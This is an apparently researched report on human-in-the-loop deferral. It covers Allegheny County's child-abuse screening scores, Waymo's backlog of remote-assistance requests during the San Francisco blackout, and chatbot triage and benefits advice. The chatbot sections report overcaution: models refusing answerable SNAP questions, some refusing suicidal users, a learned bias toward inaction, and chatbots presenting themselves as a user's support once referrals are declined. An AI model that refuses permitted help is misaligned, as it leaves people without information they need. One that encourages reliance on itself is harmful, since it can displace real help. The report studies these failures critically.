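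### A hotline that has to respond

A child-abuse hotline can't send an investigator to every family reported to it, so someone has to decide which reports to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, state law requires an investigation of every report of physical or sexual abuse. About four in five reports concern other problems, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. Staff can choose to investigate these (*screen in*) or close them (*screen out*), according to the county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

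In child protection, over-triage means a needless investigation. An official comes to the home, questions the children and parents about abuse, and in extreme cases can have a child removed. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, cite an estimate that 37% of American children are the subject of an investigation before adulthood. Under-triage can leave a child with someone who is hurting them, and *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that a missed risk can be fatal. Grimon and Mills calculated that in California between 2014 and 2019, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

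A child protection agency cannot investigate every doubtful report, just as an emergency department cannot classify every doubtful patient as urgent. If a county has 100 reports and enough staff to investigate 45, automatically investigating 20 because their facts are unclear leaves 25 investigations for the other 80.

Allegheny County began using software to help with this choice in August 2016. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool draws on the county's records to estimate how likely it is that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, and turns the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Before then, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The score now determines what the screener sees and which answer the application selects in advance:

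| Score and household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | A "high-risk" label | Investigate |
| 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or older | A "low-risk" label | Close the report |
| Anything else | The score | None |

Supervisors can override either default, and regularly do. The county used to call the high-risk default a "mandatory screen-in", which was misleading because staff could close such a report with a supervisor's approval. In its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the county reported that staff had followed the default only 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018. If the county investigates, the investigator never sees the score, so it can't affect how she judges the family.

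### When the score was wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the database queries supplying the software's data sometimes wrongly returned zero, so the score a screener saw could differ from the one the model would have given with correct data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault, which no one could ethically have introduced on purpose, to test whether staff could tell when the software was wrong.

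The study covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. It excluded reports that the law required staff to investigate, and the 7.5% of reports for which the software showed no score, usually a sign that it had too little information. The share of reports that staff investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it could, but they investigated more high-risk reports and fewer low-risk ones.

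Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited and 15% of the others. This is evidence that staff were right about the families and were not just guessing the correct score.

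Staff were less good at resisting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all reports that displayed a mandatory screen-in and 57% of those that displayed one by mistake, so they discounted the wrong labels only somewhat. Some of the investigations of mislabelled families were no doubt justified, because most of the errors were small and a family that should have scored 17 is not very different from one that scores 18.

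De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well partly because they could still hear the caller's account and open the original records, which showed the correct values. The staff had also learned the job before the software existed. The researchers asked whether people who started after the launch would be as good at spotting mistakes. Ten years after the launch, such people could make up much of the workforce. The county's review of research mentions a 2022 study in which some screeners felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

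### What later studies found

The best evidence on whether such a score helps children comes from a randomised trial that Grimon and Mills ran in Colorado, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and for families chosen at random, they could consult a similar score from 1 to 20. The score came with no default, and teams didn't have to look at it, though they did in at least 73% of decisions.

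Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although teams with and without the score investigated the same share of reports. The teams with the score therefore chose better which reports to investigate, but not by investigating more of the families with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that these teams did not have to piece together a family's history, so they had more time to ask what had changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases, including those where the team had said it was unsure.

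A mandatory threshold looks like a mistake. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if teams had been forced to investigate above a certain score, and found that people using the score as they saw fit would probably have done better. A family with a long record may score 19 even though another visit would achieve nothing, while a family that scores 9 may have a violent new partner in the home. Their estimate is less certain than the trial's results because no group in the trial worked under a mandatory rule.

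Workers elsewhere in Colorado seem to have made little use of a similar tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues analysed word-for-word transcripts of workers' discussions in Douglas County. Workers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. This doesn't contradict the trial, where the score also appears to have helped by directing attention rather than by determining the decision. But it suggests that an agency can't count on the same benefit just by installing the software.

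Findings on race and Allegheny's screening tool appear to conflict. The American Civil Liberties Union concluded in 2023 that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents, according to the incident report *Pennsylvania County's Family Screening Tool Allegedly Exhibited Discriminatory Effects*. The county's evaluation lists two studies in which the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates shrank after the launch, by 32% in one and 46% in the other, though only the second result was statistically significant. Both sides may be right, because a gap can narrow without closing. The comparison over time is also unreliable, because the later period included the pandemic and other policy changes. For example, the share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18% among reports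 that the software never scored.

The county's low-risk default also has a selective feedback problem. If the software wrongly recommends closing a report and the supervisor agrees, the county learns of the error only if somebody calls again or the child is hurt. Checking a random sample of closed reports would mean investigating families no one has a good reason to suspect. Instead, the county could wait a few weeks and phone some of the people who made the reports. In the Colorado trial, three-quarters of reports came from people such as teachers, doctors and police officers, who may well have seen the child since.

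## Waymo's backlog of requests for human help in San Francisco

A robotaxi that defers a decision while in the road holds up everyone behind it, whereas a hospital or hotline that defers a case mostly delays the person concerned. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reports. Traffic lights went out across the affected area. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many of them stopped at junctions and stayed there.

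### An evening of dark signals

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. When the software is unsure, it can ask a remote assistant to confirm that crossing is safe. The assistant sends advice but doesn't drive the car, which waits until the advice arrives. Waymo introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

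This timeline combines Waymo's January filing with the state's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026) and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo's cars begin meeting dark signals, without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
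| About 3 pm | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher reports a Waymo blocking a fire unit, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports to the city about stalled cars peak |

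Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. That is about two stops per car, although the San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car.

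Waymo cautions that ordinary congestion caused some of these stops. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. But the 7,000 crossings include several hours when the cars were operating well, so the ratio of stops to crossings must have been higher in the evening.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers this a serious undercount because its staff were too busy to write everything down. The city also couldn't see how long each stop lasted or where it happened, because Waymo treats that information as confidential.

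### Why average demand was a poor guide

The earlier office queue example assumes that deferred cases arrive independently. That is reasonable for a robotaxi fleet on most evenings, when one car meets a badly parked truck and another meets a burst pipe. But a blackout puts hundreds of cars at once in situations their software can't handle confidently.

Suppose there are $N$ cars, each with a probability $p$ of waiting for an answer at any given moment, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them. The average number waiting is $Np$ whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation, which measures how far the number usually strays from its average, is

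$$\sigma=\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}.$$

With $p=1\%$, even a small correlation makes a large difference:

| Cars | Average number waiting | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if $\rho=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8 | 2.8 | 18 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 4 | 36 |

If requests are independent, 20 remote assistants can handle 800 cars at almost any moment. A larger fleet is easier to staff, because doubling the fleet lowers the standard deviation of the number of requests from 35% of the average to 25%. If requests are correlated, the standard deviation stays at about 225% of the average. A company that plans its staffing from ordinary evenings could therefore reduce the number of assistants per car as it grows, and become less prepared each year for a blackout.

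Now suppose the traffic lights go out. Each of the 800 cars reaches a dark signal every five minutes of driving, and the software requests confirmation at one signal in four, so a moving car sends a request every 20 minutes. At first, 40 requests arrive per minute, but the 20 assistants can answer only one each per minute. The backlog grows until 400 cars are standing still, each for about 20 minutes. It stops growing there only because stationary cars don't reach any more signals. Each moving car sends requests about five times as often as on the ordinary evening, and the number of cars waiting has risen from 8 to 400.

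These staffing numbers are invented, because Waymo won't disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles. The real queue may also have been less orderly. Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Across the industry, Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests for help, and warns that they can cause longer delays than a staff shortage would alone.

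The outage also overloaded Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. People trying to report a blocked ambulance therefore had to wait, as did the cars requesting help.

### A safe stop for one car

When an automated vehicle can't or shouldn't finish its trip, it falls back to what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, the industry standard for levels of driving automation, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. This fail-safe design works well if the car can reach the kerb.

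Smith has argued for four years that the standard needs a minimum that a stop must meet to qualify. A car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has stopped without making the road much safer. Smith would arguably classify such a car at level 3, which relies on a human as the fallback, rather than level 4, where the vehicle must provide its own fallback.

A minimum standard for each car would still not account for the rest of the fleet. On a street with two lanes in one direction, drivers can steer around one stopped car, but a second car stopped beside it blocks the street to everyone, including ambulances. Cars that stop for the same reason tend to stop in the same place. Tyler Cervini, who lives in the Mission District, told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them.

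Stolte and colleagues rate a system's operability on a scale where 0 means the system is safe but provides no service. A single car stopped at the side of a quiet street scores 0. A hundred cars stopped across a city's junctions would score −1, even though each may be following the same procedure correctly.

### Software or management

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and that it did not look like a software fault. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

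The timeline supports Koopman on the suspension, which came almost an hour after requests surged and nearly three hours after dispatchers began calling. Waymo also had some earlier warning about its hotline. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

Management may not have been solely at fault. Waymo had chosen to have its software request confirmations, and was still using a rule from its early deployment, when a few unnecessary checks did little harm. It now says it is refining the checks to match its current scale. Either more staff or a better rule for when the software should request confirmation would have shortened the queue.

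Suspending the service before the streets jammed would have helped, though not immediately, because fewer cars would have had to return through the jam. Reports to the city peaked after the suspension, when cars still had to park or return to a depot, probably crossing more dark signals on the way. Waymo's own facilities had also lost power.

### Fewer questions, more trust in the software

By the end of January, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It had also added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and lets them cross with fewer confirmations. In the example above, requesting confirmation at one signal in eight instead of one in four would reduce demand to roughly what the 20 assistants could handle. Waymo told a city hearing in March that it had also given its hotline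 staff more training and set up a triage system for operational problems.

The second change removes a safeguard along with the delay. Suppose the cars had requested confirmation at a quarter of their 7,000 crossings, and staff had corrected the software on 5 of every 1,000 requests. Without those checks, about nine cars would have crossed wrongly that day. That might be much better than hundreds of cars blocking the road if the nine only edged out of turn, but it might not be if one pulled out in front of a fire engine. Neither of Waymo's accounts of the outage gives the actual rate of corrections, so outsiders can't judge whether the shorter delay justifies the added risk.

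Sharing information across a fleet can also spread mistakes. If the company marks the wrong region, or the software draws the wrong inference from a blackout, every car there may make the same error. Confirming each request separately is slow, but it gives different people a chance to notice the error.

Two recalls in 2026 show that Waymo's software can fail to stop the car when it should. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane. A later recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), concerned cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through at speed. In November, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after more encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo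 ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). None of these cases involved dark traffic signals, and cars move more slowly at city junctions. But a backup that depends on the software requesting help does nothing when the software makes a mistake without requesting it.

### What regulators asked for

In February the city asked the state to require emergency plans scaled to each company's fleet size, joint exercises to test them, and public data on where cars stop and for how long. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, had similarly called for extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size.

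California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds. If local officials close an area for an emergency, companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, so it no longer has to choose between suspending the company's permit and doing nothing.

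Companies must now report when a car becomes immobilised, and whether several of their cars did so at once. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) limits the term to cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes until a person answers its request for help doesn't count. These reports would miss more than 96% of the long stops in December, including most of those caused by the backlog.

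A bill introduced by State Senator Dave Cortese would set ratios for remote operators, NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported in May. A ratio based on ordinary demand would not have prevented the jam, as the example of 20 assistants for 800 cars shows, while one based on demand during a blackout would leave most of the staff idle most of the time. A company operating in several cities could reduce that idle time by sharing staff between them, since a blackout in San Francisco would not affect Phoenix.

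The utilities regulator, which licenses the passenger service, asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions. In August it approved Waymo's expansion into more of California (California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026)). San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the December outage and the risk of cars blocking its trolley tracks. The regulator's staff ruled the objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for road safety.

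### Fireworks and floods

San Francisco seems not to have had another blackout on that scale by early December 2026, so the new handling of dark signals has not been tested in a comparable one. Other events that affected many cars at once have tested the rest of the system. Heavy traffic after the 4 July fireworks stranded dozens of Waymos in the Presidio, a park by the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). An alert that counts requests about dark signals would not have detected this.

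On 18 November, a storm flooded several streets. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped at about 10:20 am in one of the few passable lanes. Across town, Edward Frazer had been a passenger in another Waymo for an hour and a half. It had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach the company's support staff. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that Waymo had followed the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but did not pause the service until around 11 am. That was about two hours after Frazer's trip began.

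Five days later, with more rain and unusually high tides on the way, Waymo paused service before the storm arrived. Cars already in their depots can't block a street or add to the queue of requests for human help. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports the agreement with the city, and *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the pause began at 4 am with no end date.

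This precaution does less harm at Waymo than at a benefits office, because most Waymo riders can take a bus or call another taxi. That may change as people come to rely on Waymo. Organisations of blind Californians supported its expansion, and the city's trains and light rail also cut service during the blackout. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans that account for many people depending on automated vehicles, since a city that relies on them for evacuation can't keep them all parked.

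## Chatbots that refuse or refer people elsewhere

A chatbot usually has no staff to take over a case, whereas a Waymo car can send a request for help to the company's own staff, who can see that the car is waiting. If a chatbot tells someone to call a benefits office or a crisis line, nobody there receives a record of the case or knows to expect the call. The referral works only if the person calls and somebody answers, so it is weaker than deferral inside an agency, which can at least count the people it keeps waiting.

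### One question, four replies

Suppose a mother of a toddler and a baby finds at the checkout that her food benefit hasn't arrived. She returned her renewal form three weeks ago. It is Friday evening, and she asks a chatbot what to do. If it can't settle the question, it has four fallbacks.

| Fallback | What the reply contains | What she has if no office answers before Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A statement that it can't advise on individual cases | Nothing |
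| Referral | The county office's number | A call to make on Monday |
| Limited answer with its uncertainty stated | Two likely reasons for the stop, how to tell which applies, and what to do about each | Something she can check and file tonight |
| Safety instructions, then referral | Where to get food this weekend, a warning not to water down the baby's formula, and the office's number | Possibly a meal, and a safely fed baby |

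Giving the limited answer requires the most knowledge. Under the rules of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), America's main food benefit, a household that quickly requests a hearing can often keep its benefit until the decision. But if the approved period has run out, a hearing request won't restart payment, and she has to get the office to process her form or apply again. The chatbot has no way to determine which case applies to her, but it can tell her that and have her look for the end date on her last approval letter.

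A chatbot can also combine any of these replies except refusal, whereas a benefits office often can't combine its own fallbacks. The best reply to her probably starts with how to get food for the weekend, then explains the two possibilities and gives the number.

### Advice on how soon to see a doctor

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for medical questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 case descriptions in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Each description had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 prompts, the chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the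 correct answers.

Among cases with only one correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergencies (52%). It over-triaged 83 of the 128 cases (65%) in which the patient could safely have stayed at home, mostly by recommending a scheduled visit and never by recommending an emergency department.

The 52% comes from only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 of 32 asthma attacks, but only 5 of 32 cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The chatbot identified an early sign that his breathing was failing, then discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. It missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 prompts about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook cases. The study is good evidence of a weakness with illnesses that are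 still getting worse, but it doesn't measure the general rate of missed emergencies.

The form of the answer also affects the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These are the results for the four emergency descriptions:

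| Model | Wording of the case | Form of answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | All 16 versions | One letter | 52% |
| ChatGPT Health | Basic version | One letter | 25% (1 of 4) |
| Six other models | Basic version | One letter | 17% |
| Six other models | Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter | 21% |
| Six other models | Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |

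Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had recommended same-day care. The scale has no same-day option, so the graders put these answers under 24 to 48 hours. In 60% of the free-text answers, the model also recommended more urgent care depending on something the patient had to check or report.

A nurse on a telephone line works in a similar way, but can wait for the reply. A chatbot's conditional advice leaves part of the triage to the patient. For example, it might tell the man with asthma to go to hospital if his inhaler stops helping. His inhaler has already stopped helping, but he may be too breathless or frightened to realise that the advice applies to him. Because he has already described this, a safer reply would simply tell him to go to hospital.

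Newer models also make this kind of error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three on breathing problems, with 150 replies from each. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. On high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. All three under-triaged at least three times as often as they failed to give a clear recommendation, which happened in 1.3% to 4% of replies.

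Over-triage largely results from missing information. When the description of a minor case included only symptoms, ChatGPT Health over-triaged it 95% of the time, compared with 34% when the description also included findings such as test results. People at home rarely have test results, so if 1,000 people with minor illnesses followed its advice, about 950 would seek an appointment they didn't need. Others would then wait longer, as in an emergency department.

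### When a user mentions suicide

ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner appeared in all 16 replies to a man who had thought about an overdose, but in none of the 16 when his message also included normal test results. Only four of 14 descriptions of suicidal patients triggered the banner, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for those who did. Neither a user nor a doctor could have predicted when it would appear.

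Chatbots do much better when the test is only whether they mention outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 150 scripted conversations each. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined each referral, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. All 2,550 conversations included a referral, and in all but eight it came in the first reply.

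After the user declined outside help, the chatbots that stopped recommending it sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a rank correlation of −0.80). This is worrying because a chatbot can't visit anyone or call an ambulance on its own judgment, and the user may come to rely on it instead of someone who can. But someone who has had a bad experience with a crisis line may stop talking if every reply repeats its number. Tests with scripted users can't show which approach keeps more people safe.

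Some models still refuse outright. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) evaluated eight models and found that some open-source ones refused suicidal users often enough for the researchers to study how the refusals arise inside the models. The paper cautions against relying on refusal counts alone, because a reply can contain refusal-like wording alongside meaningful support. For example, "I can't act as your therapist" is a poor reply on its own, but may be reasonable in a reply that also asks whether the person is safe right now and continues the conversation.

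### Benefits questions where refusing is a mistake

Propel, a company that makes an app for people on food benefits, published *Building a SNAP LLM eval* in April 2025. Its test included refusal as a possible answer and marked it wrong. One question is whether someone with $10,000 in the bank and no income since losing a job two months ago can get benefits. The correct answer is "no" in Texas, which limits applicants' savings, and "yes" in California, where most people face no such limit. OpenAI's o1 refused to answer the Texas question, and every OpenAI model tested either refused the California question or got it wrong. The seven models in the test scored between 48% and 80% on all 25 questions, but all of them are now old.

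Such a refusal doesn't help someone deciding whether to apply, though Propel points out that it is defensible in a very literal sense, since federal rules let only state agency staff determine eligibility.

Scoring a refusal the same as a wrong answer rewards guessing, though, because a model that tosses a coin on yes-or-no questions is right half the time and outscores one that refuses. A wrong "no" can also do more harm than a refusal, because the person may give up on a benefit they could have had. A fairer test would penalize refusals separately, as in the rules for costly deferral, and give credit for answers that are useful but incomplete. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino put one question about savings limits to about 45 models. The best reply was "maybe", with the state rules that would determine the answer, instead of a flat "no".

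Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* has 459 questions about SNAP, each with about seven criteria that policy experts checked. A model's score is the share of criteria it meets, so a bare refusal would presumably score low. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 77%, up from 68% for the best model in the original June study, but about a quarter of what the experts wanted was still missing or wrong. The scores are approximate because another model does the grading, and it agreed with the experts on 81% of the criteria they both graded.

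Asking the user questions helped far more than searching the web. In the June study, models that had to answer at once without searching met 28% of the criteria on average. Web search alone raised this to 33%, conversation alone to 53%, and both together to 58%. For the mother with the missing benefit, the most useful first reply may therefore be to ask which state she lives in and what her last letter said. Asking also delays help, but only until she answers.

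The models did worst on matters that offices don't publish, such as how a particular county reschedules a missed interview. A sample conversation shows one way to handle such a gap. A user in Missouri asked how long unspent benefits stay on the card after eligibility ends. Federal rules allow states to remove benefits either after nine months without account activity or nine months after each deposit. The model said it couldn't find out which rule Missouri used. It advised the user to spend each deposit within nine months, which is safe under both rules, and gave contact details for the office that could confirm the answer. The experts' notes show that Missouri uses the stricter rule, so a user who followed this advice would have lost no benefits, even if the office never replied.

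A chatbot can't always give advice that is safe either way. The mother could request a hearing at once in case that keeps her benefit going, but the chatbot would also need to tell her that if she lost, she might have to repay what she had received in the meantime.

### A referral that nobody answers

Vals AI reports that callers to state SNAP offices routinely wait more than an hour. During California's unemployment backlog in July 2021, staff answered about 8% of calls in one week. If each call had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who called ten times would have had a

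$$1-0.92^{10}\approx 57\%$$

chance of reaching anyone at all. A chatbot that gave such a person only the phone number would have looked responsible in its transcript, while leaving them about where they started.

People also don't always go where software sends them. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier research, cites a study in which 53% of the patients a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have recovered, or gone to a hospital whose records the researchers couldn't see. None of the studies in the review reported a serious injury or death due to the software. Still, a test that checks only whether the software made the referral would count all of these patients as safely handed over.

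Like deferrals, referrals lengthen the queue for everyone else. The chatbot's developer doesn't see this because the extra calls appear only in the office's records.

States have some influence over where models send people. Vals AI recommends that states publish a small text file that lists the pages language models should treat as authoritative and specifies when to direct users to a hotline instead of guessing. Maryland is one of only two states and territories with such a file. The file should improve referrals for urgent matters, but if the instructions are to send every uncertain question to a hotline, the hotline will need more staff.

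On the SNAP test, Claude Opus 5 needed about 30 minutes of working time to answer each question in detail, at a cost of about $4. Many waits on hold are longer, and the chatbot is available on a Friday night, but someone standing at a checkout needs a quicker first reply.

### Models that favour inaction

Models may also be biased towards doing nothing. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people across four studies. The first used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did when breaking a moral rule would have produced a better outcome. The second study found that most models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. Both biases appeared again in everyday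 dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The last study compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and found that this training was the likely source of the biases.

A later test by Lee and colleagues found the same kind of bias in eight models, but its strength varied widely. Together, these findings are good evidence that some models' judgments depend on which option counts as doing nothing.

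The studies don't show how often a deployed chatbot wrongly refuses someone. Their dilemmas usually offer two options and supply all the facts, whereas a chatbot can ask a question, give both sides or suggest a third course. Forcing a choice can also change a model's answer. In another medical experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department for an asthma attack in 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. A model's preference for "no" could likewise shrink or grow when it can write freely.

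Developers could test whether a model in ordinary use advises against whatever users propose. Some simulated users could ask whether to challenge a stopped benefit now, and others whether to wait for the office to write. A model that advises against both gives users no usable advice, so the benefit stays stopped.

### What three developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude holds that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe and lists the drawbacks of unhelpful replies. These include failing to provide useful information and failing to support people seeking access to important resources, which closely describes the mother's situation. Anthropic considers the risk of being too cautious as real as the risk of being harmful, but accepts that refusing is sometimes worth the drawbacks. The constitution also sets minimum protections that businesses building on Claude can't remove.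 Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information or point to emergency services when a life is at risk.

The argument for this approach is that refusals can also harm people, and a fixed list of forbidden topics wouldn't account for that harm. The approach's weakness is that it relies on the model's judgment in each case, which outsiders can't easily predict or check.

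OpenAI changed what it rewards in training. Its earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the method it introduced with GPT-5, which judges the reply instead of the request. The reward is

$$r=h\times s,$$

where $h$ is the reply's helpfulness and $s$ its safety, each between 0 and 1. Suppose someone asks how much current will set off a firework, which could be for a display or a bomb. A refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. Full wiring instructions might score 0.2 and 1, for a reward of 0.2. General safety guidance that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.95 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.57, so training favours it over both extremes.

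This suits requests where the model can't tell a good motive from a bad one, because it no longer has to guess. It suits the benefits question less well, because the safety score concerns content that OpenAI's policies restrict, and a wrong deadline for requesting a hearing doesn't violate those policies. The error would have to show up in the helpfulness score, and a grader who doesn't know the state's rules may miss it.

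Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published for consultation in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft deals mainly with what models do, whereas the other two approaches apply most directly to what models say. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes the code as a 37-page document that aims to keep people in meaningful control and to guide the company's models from 2027.

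The argument for Microsoft's rule is that people can correct a failure they can see, while a model that works around a barrier may do damage before anyone notices. The model may also misjudge why the barrier is there. Suppose the mother had asked an agent to renew her benefit online, and the state's website required her to sign the form herself under penalty of perjury. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent should stop at that point. Signing for her would finish the task, but could leave her answerable for statements she had never read.

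This is compatible with Anthropic's view that unhelpfulness has downsides, as long as the person learns of the failure in time. If the agent stops at the signature page a week before the deadline and tells her what remains to be done, she loses a few minutes. But if it stops at 11 pm on the last day and she doesn't read the message until morning, her benefit ends even though the agent obeyed the rule.

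## How to specify an abstention policy

The mother whose agent stopped at the signature page lost her benefit because nobody had decided in advance what should happen to her next. An agency makes that decision before launch by agreeing on a written abstention policy, which covers when the software should step back and what people receive while they wait.

### Ten entries

The right-hand column fills in the policy for New Zealand's annual benefit checks, which the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) runs.

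| Entry | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When software must not decide | The client reports a change, answers incompletely or doesn't answer |
| Interim treatment | What the person receives from then on | The current payment at the current rate |
| Decision-maker | A role and its powers | A case officer who can raise, lower, continue or stop payment |
| Capacity and forecast | Cases expected, minutes per case, cases staff can finish | 443 cases a day expected, 550 possible |
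| Deadline | When the agency must decide | 20 working days after the answer arrives |
| If the deadline passes | An outcome that needs no further action by staff | Payment continues, and any increase the client claimed starts provisionally |
| Surge rule | A number that triggers it, and what changes | When the backlog exceeds ten days' work, MSD sends fewer notices |
| Notice and appeal | What the agency tells the person, and how she can object | A receipt the same day, and a person to handle any challenge |
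| Correction of harm | What the agency restores, and under what law | Arrears within two days, plus late fees that the delay caused |
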